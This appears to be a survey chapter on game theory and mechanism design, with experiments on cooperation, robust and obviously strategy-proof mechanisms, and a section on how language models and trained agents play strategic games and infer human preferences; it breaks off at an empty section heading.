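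In 2018, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reanalysed earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma and ran a new one. In the new experiment, each player got 51 for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the harder version a lone defector got 87 and a lone cooperator 5, and in the easier one they got 63 and 22. Each game lasted four or eight rounds.

Backward induction predicts defection in all four games, but the games differ in their threshold, which is how likely the opponent must be to reciprocate before cooperating for as long as he does earns more than always defecting. This is almost the same threshold as 1/(2N − 1) above, except that the cooperative plan no longer includes a defection in the last round. Cooperating never earns more in the harder four-round game. The threshold is 41 per cent in both the harder eight-round game and the easier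 four-round one, and 19 per cent in the easier eight-round game. Embrey and colleagues found that this threshold explains an important part of how initial cooperation varies between games.

With experience, behaviour then moved towards backward induction. In all four versions, people came to use plans to cooperate up to some round, as long as the other player did, and defect after it. As they played more games, the first defection came earlier. This drift would not occur if players were already in equilibrium and held a fixed belief that their opponent might be a tit-for-tat type. Instead, people seem to have learned when their opponents tend to defect and tried to defect one round earlier. The unravelling was slow, though, and the learning model that Embrey and colleagues estimated from individual choices suggests that it can stay slow for a long time where cooperation is most valuable.

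## Rules and mechanisms built to tolerate wrong assumptions

In the earlier sections, the game was fixed and the analyst predicted how people would play it. Someone who writes a contract or sets up an auction can choose the rules of the game, which economists call a *mechanism*. Ideally, a mechanism's outcome wouldn't depend much on what the participants believe about one another, but some famous mechanisms depend heavily on those beliefs.

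### A contract that should make the buyer honest

A buyer and a seller agree to trade a good whose quality they will both learn later. It will be worth 14 to the buyer if the quality is high and 10 if it is low, and they want the price to match. No court can check the quality, so the contract can refer only to what the two of them say. Moore and Repullo (1988) showed that a mechanism with at most three stages can enforce almost any rule in economic settings like this one. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through an example they take from Hart and Moore:

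1. The buyer announces "high" or "low". If he announces "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces "low", the seller can let this stand, in which case he pays 10, or she can challenge him.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys, the seller gets the 6 and the fine. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 as well, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

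When both know the quality, backward induction leads the buyer to report it honestly. Suppose the quality is high and the buyer announces "low". If challenged, he will buy, because buying gains him 8 and the coin toss is worth 7. The seller therefore challenges, which gets her 15 instead of 10. The buyer ends up with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, whereas honesty would have given him 0. If the quality is low, a challenged buyer refuses, because buying gains him 4 and the coin toss is worth 5. Challenging would then leave the seller with 5 − 9 = −4, so she does not challenge an honest "low".

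### How a small private doubt undoes it

Now suppose the two qualities are equally likely and each party sees only a private signal of the quality. The seller's signal is wrong about 1 per cent of the time and the buyer's about 0.01 per cent. This doubt is very small, because the quality is common 0.98-belief whenever both signals are right.

If the buyer always reported his signal honestly, a seller with a high signal who heard "low" would know that their signals disagreed. Her own signal is 200 times more likely to be the wrong one, so she would think the quality low with probability 99.5 per cent and would not challenge. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, because a buyer with a high signal could announce "low" and pay 10 for a good worth 14.

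Common *p*-belief protects strict equilibria, but the truthful equilibrium here isn't strict. When an honest buyer announces "high", the game ends before the seller moves. Her plan to challenge lies therefore never earns her anything, and a slight doubt is enough to change it.

Aghion and colleagues also prove that the frequency of lies and the share of lies that go unchallenged can't both fall to zero as the noise vanishes. Announcements can still be mostly honest. The numbers above allow an equilibrium in which a buyer with a high signal lies about 3 per cent of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges about four-fifths of "low" announcements.

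A second pattern of noise does more damage. Suppose the low signal is almost certainly right when the signals disagree. Then there is an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges him. If she challenged, he would conclude that the quality was low after all and refuse the good, and she would have to pay the fine.

The problem extends beyond this contract. A rule is *Maskin monotonic* if it keeps choosing the same outcome whenever a change of circumstances doesn't lower that outcome in anybody's ranking. The rule in the example fails this test because it switches from trade at 10 when quality is low to trade at 14 when quality is high, even though trade at 10 falls in nobody's ranking. Aghion and colleagues show that any finite multi-stage mechanism enforcing a non-monotonic rule has a bad equilibrium under some arbitrarily small doubt.

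*Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016) objects that people usually know their own preferences better than others do, and considers only uncertainty for which this is true. That restriction wouldn't be enough to restore full honesty in the example, because the argument about the first pattern of noise still holds when the buyer knows the quality for certain.

### The mechanism in the laboratory

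Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2014), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation under Perfect and Almost Perfect Information*, tested a similar contract on 348 students in Melbourne. The good was worth 70 or 20, the price was half the value the buyer announced, and the fines were 25. Sellers could challenge a "high" announcement as well as a "low" one. A challenged buyer could buy for 25 if he had announced "low" and for 75 if he had announced "high".

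| | Signals always right | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers with a high signal who announced "low" | 30.8% | 45.9% | 52.2% |
| Sellers with a high signal who challenged "low" | 93.4% | 85.2% | 88.6% |
| Sellers with a low signal who challenged "low" | 4.1% | 20.7% | 18.8% |

In further sessions where only 1 per cent of signals were wrong, buyers lied about as often as they did with 5 per cent.

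The first column is perhaps the more surprising one, since everyone was certain of the quality and the buyers' doubts were about the sellers. An honest buyer of a high-quality good gets 35, or −25 if the seller challenges him. A liar gets 60, or 20 if challenged. In follow-up sessions without noise, the experimenters paid buyers for accurate beliefs. On average, buyers expected sellers to challenge an honest "high" 30 per cent of the time and a lie 59 per cent of the time. The true rates were 9 and 85 per cent. Under the buyers' average beliefs, the expected payoff is about 17 from honesty and about 37 from lying. At the true rates, it is about 29.5 from honesty and 26 from lying. Even most of the buyers who told the truth believed they would have earned more by lying, so the fines can't explain their honesty.

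When the experimenters barred sellers from challenging a "high" announcement, the share of lies in the second half of sessions fell to 7 per cent without noise and 27 per cent with 10 per cent noise. Removing this unnecessary option took away most of the fear, but noise still led to more lies.

*Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) reports a different problem. In the experiment, the seller first chose how much effort to put into the good, which could therefore have many values, and both parties knew its value. Buyers typically understated the value slightly, and sellers seldom challenged them. Challenged buyers refused the counter-offer in 80 per cent of cases, although accepting it would have paid them more. Most pairs dropped the mechanism when they could. With lower fines, buyers told the truth only 34.5 per cent of the time, and 36 per cent of pairs kept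 the mechanism.

The likely reason is revenge. Let *v* be the good's value, *p̂* the counter-offer price, and *F*_B and *F*_S the two fines. By the time the buyer sees the counter-offer, he has already paid his fine. Refusing costs him *v* − *p̂*, and it costs the seller *p̂* + *F*_B + *F*_S. According to Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, an aggrieved buyer refuses if the amount he would pay to destroy one unit of the seller's money is above

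$$\frac{v-\hat p}{\hat p+F_B+F_S}.$$

In the Melbourne experiment, this ratio was 45/75 = 0.6 after a lie, and buyers accepted the counter-offer over 90 per cent of the time. After a small lie, the counter-offer is just below the true value, so a buyer who rejects it in revenge loses almost nothing. Raising the fines makes revenge cheaper still, although the standard theory treats large fines as harmless because nobody pays them in equilibrium.

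The appendix proves that if the price is meant to vary with the value, every mechanism of this form fails for some distribution of such feelings. The proposed remedy is a mechanism that makes the seller feel aggrieved exactly when she should challenge, so that her wish to retaliate helps enforce the contract. Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021), in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, report high rates of truth-telling and efficiency with their redesigned mechanism. In 2023, Yi-Chun Chen and colleagues used a different, two-stage mechanism in which both parties report simultaneously. It also did well in the laboratory, with and without noise.

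### Rules that make beliefs irrelevant

A designer can avoid these problems altogether by choosing rules that make honesty best whatever the others do. In a *second-price auction*, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the prize is worth 70 to a bidder. Bidding 80 instead of 70 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 70 and 80, and then she wins but pays more than the prize is worth to her. Bidding 65 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 65 and 70, and then she loses a prize she could have won for less than 70. She can never do better than bidding 70, so she needs no opinion about her rivals' values, beliefs or rationality. If she had to pay her own bid, she would want to bid just over the best rival bid whenever that was below 70, so she would have to guess what her rivals would bid.

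Rules that make honest reports a dominant strategy in this way are called *strategy-proof*, and this requirement excludes many mechanisms. In the contract between the buyer and the seller, trade always takes place, so a strategy-proof price must be the same for both announcements. Otherwise the buyer would always make the one with the lower price. The parties would therefore have to give up a price that depends on the announcement, which is what they wanted from the contract.

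In other settings, making honesty dominant costs the designer money. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and is worth 70 to one person and 60 to another. The designer can make honesty dominant by building the bridge if the reported values add up to at least 100 and charging each person 100 minus the other's report. They then pay 40 and 30, which leaves her 30 short. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved in the 1970s that when the designer can't use payments and people may rank three or more possible outcomes in any order, the only strategy-proof rules let one person dictate the outcome.

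Strategy-proofness is usually too strong a requirement when one person's information affects the value to another. Suppose two bidders for an oil field have signals *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the field is worth *s*₁ + *s*₂/2 to the first and *s*₂ + *s*₁/2 to the second. The bidder who reports the higher signal wins and pays 1.5 times the other's report. With signals of 60 and 40, the first bidder wins a field worth 80 to her and pays 60. If her signal were 30, the field would be worth only 50 to her, so she wouldn't want to win at that price. Honesty is best for her whatever the second bidder's signal is, *provided that he reports it honestly*. If he reported 56 instead of 40, honesty would make her pay 84 for a field worth 80. The rule is *ex post incentive compatible*, which means that if everyone reports honestly, no bidder would regret doing so after learning everyone's information.

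In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked when a designer can count on an honest equilibrium whatever the participants' beliefs and higher-order beliefs about one another. Ex post incentive compatibility is enough, because those beliefs then don't matter. They proved that it is also necessary if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of the participants' information, or if she fixes only who gets what and can set payments freely. It may not be necessary if payments have to balance.

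This kind of robustness allows for different beliefs about others' information, but not for doubts about whether others will be honest. It can also be impossible to achieve. Philippe Jehiel and colleagues showed in 2006 that when each person's information has several dimensions and affects the others' values, the only deterministic rules that are robust in this way in almost every setting are those that ignore the information.

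### When dominant strategies cost the seller nothing

A seller who wants revenue may be reluctant to ignore bidders' beliefs. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how valuable those beliefs can be. Suppose bidders with high values think high-value rivals are more likely than other bidders do. The seller can then attach to each value a bidder might report a bet on the rivals' values that only a bidder with that value would accept. In theory, this lets her extract almost everything the prize is worth. But the bets have to match the bidders' beliefs precisely, and a seller who misjudges those beliefs may attract the wrong reports or none at all.

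Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely defended simpler auctions in 2007. Their seller has an estimate of how bidders' values are distributed but does not know what bidders believe about each other, so she judges each auction by the lowest expected revenue it could bring under any beliefs. If the distribution of values meets a regularity condition, no auction beats the best dominant-strategy auction by this standard, because there is always some pattern of beliefs under which side bets gain her nothing. For two bidders with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best dominant-strategy auction is a second-price auction with a minimum bid of 50. It brings in about 41.7 on average, compared with 33.3 without the minimum.

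Chung and Ely's argument depends on the seller caring only about the worst case. Tilman Börgers replied in 2017 that some other auctions never do worse than the dominant-strategy one and sometimes do better, for example by letting bidders with different beliefs bet against one another while the seller takes a share. A seller who agrees with Chung and Ely about the worst case would still have a reason to prefer these auctions.

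### Rules that participants can see through

A dominant strategy is useful only if people recognise it. The argument for bidding 70 in the second-price auction compares a bidder's options separately for each possible rival bid. Someone who doesn't reason this way may well think that bidding 80 improves her chances at no cost.

Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) introduces a stricter requirement. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, wherever an alternative first departs from it, the worst possible result of sticking to the strategy is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Consider an auction where the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose the price has reached 40 and the prize is worth 70 to a bidder who is still in. If she stays and plans to leave at 70, the worst she can get is 0, which is also what she gets if she leaves now. Staying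 is therefore obviously right, and above 70 leaving is obviously right for a similar reason.

Bidding one's true value in a second-price sealed-bid auction is dominant but not obviously dominant. A bidder who values the item at 70 may earn nothing by bidding 70, while a bid of 80 may win against a rival bid of 1 and earn 69. A bid of 70 would also have earned 69 against that rival, but she has to consider each possible rival bid separately to see this. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who can't reason case by case can still recognise it as dominant.

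In one of his experiments, groups of four received prizes in an order set by random priority numbers. About 36 per cent of games ended differently from the dominant-strategy outcome when people submitted ranked lists in advance, compared with about 7 per cent when they picked in turn. Standard theory predicts no difference, because honesty was a dominant strategy in both versions.

Few mechanisms are obviously strategy-proof. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in 2018 that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can in general produce the stable matchings that many school-choice systems aim for. Even where such a mechanism exists, participants may have to be present while the price rises or when their turn comes, which a sealed bid doesn't require.

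### Tolerating a few irrational participants

Under a strategy-proof rule, no participant can gain by lying, whatever errors others make, but those errors can still lead to a bad outcome. Kfir Eliaz's *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (2002) addresses this problem for groups in which at most *k* people are *faulty*, meaning that they may do anything, and nobody knows who they are. In a *k-fault-tolerant* equilibrium, each non-faulty player's action is a best response whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do.

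Suppose nine people know the facts of a dispute, each reports them, and the decision follows the majority. If three are faulty and five others are honest, the five form a majority, so the ninth person can't gain by lying and the decision is right. But for the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for everyone who isn't faulty to tell the same lie. Removing such equilibria takes a more elaborate mechanism. Eliaz showed that one exists for rules that satisfy a stronger form of Maskin's condition and give no individual a veto, if there are at least three players and the number of faulty players, *k*, is less than half the total minus one. With nine players, such a mechanism can therefore tolerate three faulty ones.

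Computer scientists also worry about groups who cheat together. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern combined the two concerns in 2006. In a *(k,t)-robust* equilibrium:

- nobody who follows the equilibrium is worse off when up to *t* others behave arbitrarily;
- no coalition of up to *k* players can make any of its members better off by deviating together, even when up to *t* others behave arbitrarily.

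A Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust. In the A/B game, (B, B) is (2,0)-robust, because both players already get the highest payoff in the game. But it doesn't tolerate a single faulty player, because if one player switches to A, the other's payoff falls by 5 units. At (A, A), a faulty opponent can't hurt the other player, but the two players can gain by moving together to (B, B). Neither equilibrium is (1,1)-robust.

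A trusted mediator can make stronger guarantees possible. Abraham and colleagues found that players can in general replace the mediator by exchanging messages among themselves if there are more than 3(*k* + *t*) players, where *k* is the number of colluders and *t* the number of faulty players. Ten players can therefore tolerate any mix of the two that adds up to three. Finding a robust equilibrium in the first place is often harder, because in many economic games a person who refuses to trade harms the others, whatever strategies they choose.

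### Reporting every outcome the information allows

An analyst who can't change the rules can still avoid guessing what the players know. *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, which Bergemann and Morris developed in the 2010s, extends correlated equilibrium to games with uncertain payoffs. A mediator who knows the state recommends an action to each player, and each player must want to obey given her recommendation and whatever else she knows. Koh (2021), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, explains that the concept captures the outcomes that could arise in ordinary equilibrium if the players had more information than the analyst assumed.

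Suppose B in the A/B game means joining a project that is good or bad with equal probability. If the project is good, the usual payoffs apply, and if it is bad, B yields −3 whatever the other player does. The analyst knows only this and wants to find the range of possible probabilities that both players join.

Write π with a superscript g or b for the state and subscripts for the player's own action and the other's. A player told to choose B obeys if

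$$2\pi^g_{BB}-3\pi^g_{BA}-3\left(\pi^b_{BB}+\pi^b_{BA}\right)\ge 0.$$

Joint participation is most likely when the mediator always recommends (B, B) if the project is good and never recommends a mismatch. The condition becomes 2(1/2) − 3π^b_BB ≥ 0, so the mediator can also recommend (B, B) in bad states with a total probability of up to 1/3. Players told to choose A know that the project is bad, so they also obey. Both players therefore join with probability at most 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6. The minimum is 0, since nobody wants to join alone.

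If the players knew nothing about the project, joining (B) would be worth at most −0.5 and they would never join. If they knew its quality, they would join at most half the time. Participation is highest when both players see a favourable report that is issued for every good project and two-thirds of bad ones. After such a report, the project is good with probability 3/5, which is just high enough for them to join. An analyst who considered only the first two cases would miss this one.

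The range narrows if the analyst knows more about what the players know. If she is sure that both players can tell good projects from bad, the top of the range falls from 5/6 to 1/2. Under Morris and Ui's belief-invariant version, in which players learn nothing about the state from their own recommendations, only A is left.

The main drawback of assuming so little is that the estimated ranges are wide. Koh used data on where McDonald's and Burger King have opened US restaurants to estimate what drives their decisions. Under common assumptions about what the chains know, there could be no estimates that fitted the data, while assuming nothing about what they know left too many to be informative. A useful compromise was to assume that McDonald's knows its own prospects accurately and that Burger King may know nothing.

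Koh also narrowed the range by requiring that neither chain would want to change its decision after seeing the other's, which is reasonable for restaurants that have stood near each other for years. With the same assumptions about information, the resulting set of estimates had at most 5 per cent of the volume of the set under Bayes correlated equilibrium.

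## Artificial agents as players

A computer program can meet some of the assumptions in the first section more closely than a person can. It can calculate a best response the same way every time, two players can be exact copies of each other, and one program can in principle read another's code before it moves. Other assumptions fit programs less well. A *language model*, a program trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce text, has no list of preferences to look up, and its choices can change with the wording of the game. An agent negotiating online often can't tell which model or version it is facing, or whether the other player is a person.

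### Copies and readable code

Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play the A/B game and receive identical inputs. They always choose the same action, so there is no risk of a mismatch, and whoever writes the program only has to compare a payoff of 0 from A with 2 from B. But choosing identically is a disadvantage in games where the players should act differently, and copies that receive different inputs may choose differently.

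Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that players who submit programs able to read one another can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. One such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, neither gains by switching to a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. But the arrangement is fragile, because a single extra space in one program makes both defect.

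Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) removes the need for the programs to have identical text. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and each program back up the chain then copies that cooperation. With ε = 0.01, this takes about 100 steps on average. The mechanism is again contagion, with the small chance of unconditional cooperation in the role of the committed type.

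These results are hard to apply to language models. Another player can't tell what a model will do by reading its billions of parameters, and usually can't check that the model it was shown is the one making the decision. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also points out that researchers have less often tested models that can neither exchange messages nor learn from earlier rounds, which is where similar reasoning between players would matter most.

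### How many steps models can take

People rarely reason beyond two or three steps of "they think that I think". Language models can now reason much further, at least when the prompt says how deeply the opponent reasons. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6, Gemma 4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro at depths of up to ten. They used games in which each depth leads to a different action, and avoided the standard versions of well-known games because the models have probably seen the solutions in training.

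In one of these games, each player asks for an amount between 50 and 70 and receives it. A player who asks for 2 less than the other also receives a bonus of 24, and a player who asks for 1 less receives a bonus of 8. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. The table gives the lowest and highest rates at which the four models chose the action at exactly the right depth.

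| Game | Prompt states the opponent's level | Model sees 30 of the opponent's past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| Five players in a ring | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score in every range in the first column. Beyond level 4 it usually stopped one step short, but the best responses it worked out were correct. If we count answers within one level of the target as correct, every model scored above 80 per cent in every game.

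In two games, the models performed much worse when they had to infer a simulated opponent's depth of reasoning from its past moves, even though the opponent played fairly consistently. They did worse still against more erratic opponents. These models could therefore calculate the reply to a given depth much more reliably than they could infer the depth from play.

This weakens one defence of coordination in the e-mail game. Rubinstein doubted that people would follow the induction to A, but a model that can take ten steps on request might follow it much of the way. It is unclear whether it would do so unprompted, since Zhang and Sarkar's prompts pointed to the opponent's level or to a record of past play.

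Models also change their play when the prompt describes a different opponent. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, October 2025) asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to guess two-thirds of the average. Each model made 50 guesses against humans, 50 against other AI models and 50 against "AI models like you". Twenty-one models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. The other seven, mostly older or smaller models, did not guess clearly lower against AIs. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for instance, had a median guess of 50 against every opponent.

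Twenty is a sensible guess against people, because the human averages of 33 to 37 reported earlier put the winning number between 22 and 25. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues in which frontier models guessed around 18, a little below that range.

Zero is a good guess only if nearly all the other models also guess close to zero. Going by Kim's summary figures, the 28 models' average guess against AIs was roughly 9, so the winning number in a group with one of each model would be about 6. The models that guessed 0 acted as if rationality were common knowledge among the AIs, which was not the case in this mixed population.

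Kim interprets the differences as self-awareness and concludes that the models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The evidence that they rank themselves above other AIs is thin, because the median guess was the same for "other AI models" as for "AI models like you" and the means differed by only a point or two. The data do show that most of these models expect AI players to reason further than people. However, the opponents existed only in the prompt, and according to *BehaviorBench* (2026) few studies have tested models against records of real human play.

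### When a model should be unpredictable

Consistency is a weakness in games where a player should be hard to predict. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models, among them GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a matching pennies game with the same proportions as Goeree and Holt's. In one version the prizes in dollars were:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
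| **Bottom** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time and the column player chooses Left one time in eight. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, all six chose Top in at least 95 per cent of their replies, close to the 96 per cent of Goeree and Holt's subjects who did so. A column player who expects this always chooses Right. Against a model that chooses Top 97 per cent of the time, the column player then earns an average of $19.70, compared with $15 in equilibrium, and the model earns $10.30, compared with $18.75.

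If we replace the 80 with 20, both players should mix evenly. The models instead chose whichever action was listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, and each of the three commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. Because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, the models chose Top almost exactly half the time as row players, which looked like even mixing.

This casts doubt on the finding in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) that models came close to the equilibrium mixture in matching pennies. That study also randomised the order of the options, so a fixed preference for the first option would have looked like mixing there too.

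Foster then removed the opponent and told the models which probabilities to use. Without help, no model reliably followed them, and showing a model its earlier choices didn't fix this. Access to a random number generator helped a lot, but most models remained exploitable in the game itself.

Unlike a person who plays badly in this way, a popular model may amount to thousands of predictable opponents, because someone who learns its habits in one negotiation might exploit them against everyone else who has delegated decisions to it. The same habits could help two copies of the model coordinate, provided that both receive the options in the same order.

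### Cooperation that changes between versions

Early results on repeated games are now mainly of historical interest. In Akata and colleagues' 2025 study, the more capable models did well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma but failed to coordinate in the *battle of the sexes*, where two players want to choose the same option but disagree about which. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), GPT-4 also tended not to resume cooperating after its opponent defected once, and it did not adjust its play to how likely the game was to continue.

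Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, including newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Coordination scores differed modestly between models, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85, and left considerable room for mismatches. The coordination category includes matching pennies, although the players' interests conflict in that game. Cooperation varied far more. The table gives cooperation rates for three models in the prisoner's dilemma and related games.

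| | Overall | After the other player cooperated | After the other player defected | Round 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

The overall rates aren't strictly comparable. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. But the second column shows that the difference in opponents can't explain most of the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano.

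Affonso's basic prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds and has the same payoffs as the one in the section on repeated play, so cooperation is worth trying if the opponent has at least about a 5 per cent chance of reciprocating. Many of the models Affonso tested reciprocate, so GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is a poor plan against a mixture of them. Gemini 3 Pro roughly follows the cooperative plan from that section, including the defection in the last round, so an opponent who knew this would defect in round 9.

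Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, because it often cooperates in the last round, when nobody can punish a defection. A model that copied the other player's last move and ignored the round number would do the same. Affonso accepts that the design can't rule out this kind of explanation.

Teo found that Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, ignored the round number in a game about contributing to a shared fund. The models didn't reduce their contributions in the final round, even though the prompt explicitly identified it. Their contributions stayed flat or rose over time, whereas people's fell. Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero shows that language models no longer all ignore the round number.

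A new version of a model can behave very differently from the one it replaces. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time, but GPT-5 Mini only 6.3 per cent. Among Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. Each release changes the mix of types that other players may meet, so a prior based on last year's opponents may be wrong.

### Equilibrium through training

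Players can also reach an equilibrium without reasoning about one another. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash* describes a standard model of this, the *replicator dynamics*, in which actions that earn more than average become more common and those that earn less become rarer. The model covers natural selection, imitation and some forms of trial-and-error learning.

In the A/B game, let *x* be the share of a large population that plays B. B then earns 5*x* − 3 on average and A earns 0, so *x* changes at the rate

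$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(5x-3).$$

Everyone ends up playing B if more than 3/5 of the population starts with it, and A if fewer do. A population that starts by choosing at random ends up playing A. The agents don't need beliefs about each other's rationality, let alone common knowledge of it.

Learning removes some equilibria that aren't strict, such as (B, B) in state a of the e-mail game, but a population can settle on others. Suppose an aggressive player gets 2 against a peaceful one, who gets 0. Two peaceful players get 1 each, and two aggressive players lose 1 each. The population settles at half aggressive and half peaceful, because whichever type is rarer earns more. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors, the population never settles, and the most common action keeps changing.

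Developers often train game-playing programs by *self-play*, in which a program plays against copies of itself and adjusts towards whatever worked. This prepares a program well for unfamiliar opponents in two-player zero-sum games, because an opponent's mistakes can only help a player who follows an equilibrium strategy. When players have to cooperate, an unexpected move by a partner can ruin a plan that relied on a different move.

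In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested trained programs in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen to prepare and deliver soup. Programs trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Programs trained alongside a model of human play, fitted to recorded games, did better with people than the self-play programs did.

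Hengyuan Hu and colleagues showed in 2020 how a training method can avoid arbitrary conventions. In their example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine at random, so two programs trained separately match only one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. Their method, *other-play*, randomly relabels the equivalent levers for the partner during training. The program learns that it can't rely on any of the nine and chooses the tenth, which scores 0.9 every time with a partner trained in the same way.

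Other-play still requires the two developers to agree on the training method and on which options are equivalent. To that extent, it moves the common-knowledge assumption from the players to their developers. Johannes Treutlein and colleagues showed in 2021 that even this agreement may not be enough, because several incompatible policies can be equally good by the standard of other-play. The developers then also need a shared way to break ties.

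In *OvercookedV2* (2025), Tobias Gessler and colleagues found that programs trained on Overcooked failed with unfamiliar partners largely because they faced situations they had never met in self-play. When the researchers added such situations to the training, separately trained programs coordinated well. The researchers concluded that the original game is a poor test of conventions and built a harder version in which players have different information.

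Kunal Jha and colleagues reached a compatible result in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). They trained each program with a single partner across a huge number of generated kitchen layouts, and the resulting programs worked better with real people than those trained by competing methods. So part of what looked like a failure to share conventions was a lack of varied experience. The original difficulty remains in the lever game, which has no new situations to learn from.

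### An assistant that misreads a person

An assistant that learns what a person wants by watching or listening to her needs a model of how she chooses. Suppose it has to hand her one of two mugs, only one of which has a lid, and she wants the lidded one with probability 0.7. The word "mug" fits both, and "lid" fits only one. A *literal* speaker picks at random among the words that fit, so when she wants the lidded mug, she says "mug" half the time. A *pedagogic* speaker is trying to teach the assistant what she wants, so she always says "lid" when she wants that mug.

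An assistant that expects a literal speaker and hears "mug" hands over the one with the lid, because the probabilities are 0.35 and 0.3. An assistant that expects a pedagogic speaker hands over the plain one. They pick the right mug this often:

| | Assistant expects a literal speaker | Assistant expects a pedagogic speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker is literal** | 70% | 65% |
| **Speaker is pedagogic** | 70% | 100% |

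Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that when a person and an assistant have the same goal, it is safer for the assistant to assume that the person is literal than that she is pedagogic. If she is literal, an assistant that assumes so does at least as well as any other. If she is pedagogic, she is adapting to a literal-minded assistant, so that assistant does at least as well as it would if she were literal. The worst case under the literal assumption is therefore at least as good as under the pedagogic one. In level-k terms, if a literal person is at level 0, an assistant that expects a pedagogic person is at level 3, and the theorem is a reason for it not to overestimate how many levels deep the person reasons.

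The theorem does not show which assumption is better on average. In the example, assuming a pedagogic speaker gains 30 percentage points when right and loses 5 when wrong, so it is the better assumption if the chance that she is pedagogic exceeds 1/7. In experiments with human data, Milli and Dragan found that performance was sensitive to the pedagogic assumption, which gives some reason for caution.

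Researchers later studied how much a slightly wrong model of a person matters. Many systems infer a person's preferences from her choices by assuming the logit rule from the section on noisy choice. Under this rule with λ = 1, someone who chooses her favourite of two options 99 per cent of the time must value it ln 99 ≈ 4.6 units more than the other. If she chooses it 99.9 per cent of the time, the difference is 6.9 units. The inferred difference grows without limit as the frequency approaches 100 per cent, so a tiny change in behaviour can change the inferred preference by an arbitrarily large amount.

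*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2023) proves that small, specially constructed biases in a person's behavior can cause arbitrarily large errors in the preferences inferred from it. The paper also gives conditions, which it presents as reasonable, under which the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors. A designer therefore can't assume that a nearly correct model of human choice is good enough, and has to check whether conditions like those in the 2023 paper hold.

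### An AI agent that misunderstands its evaluation

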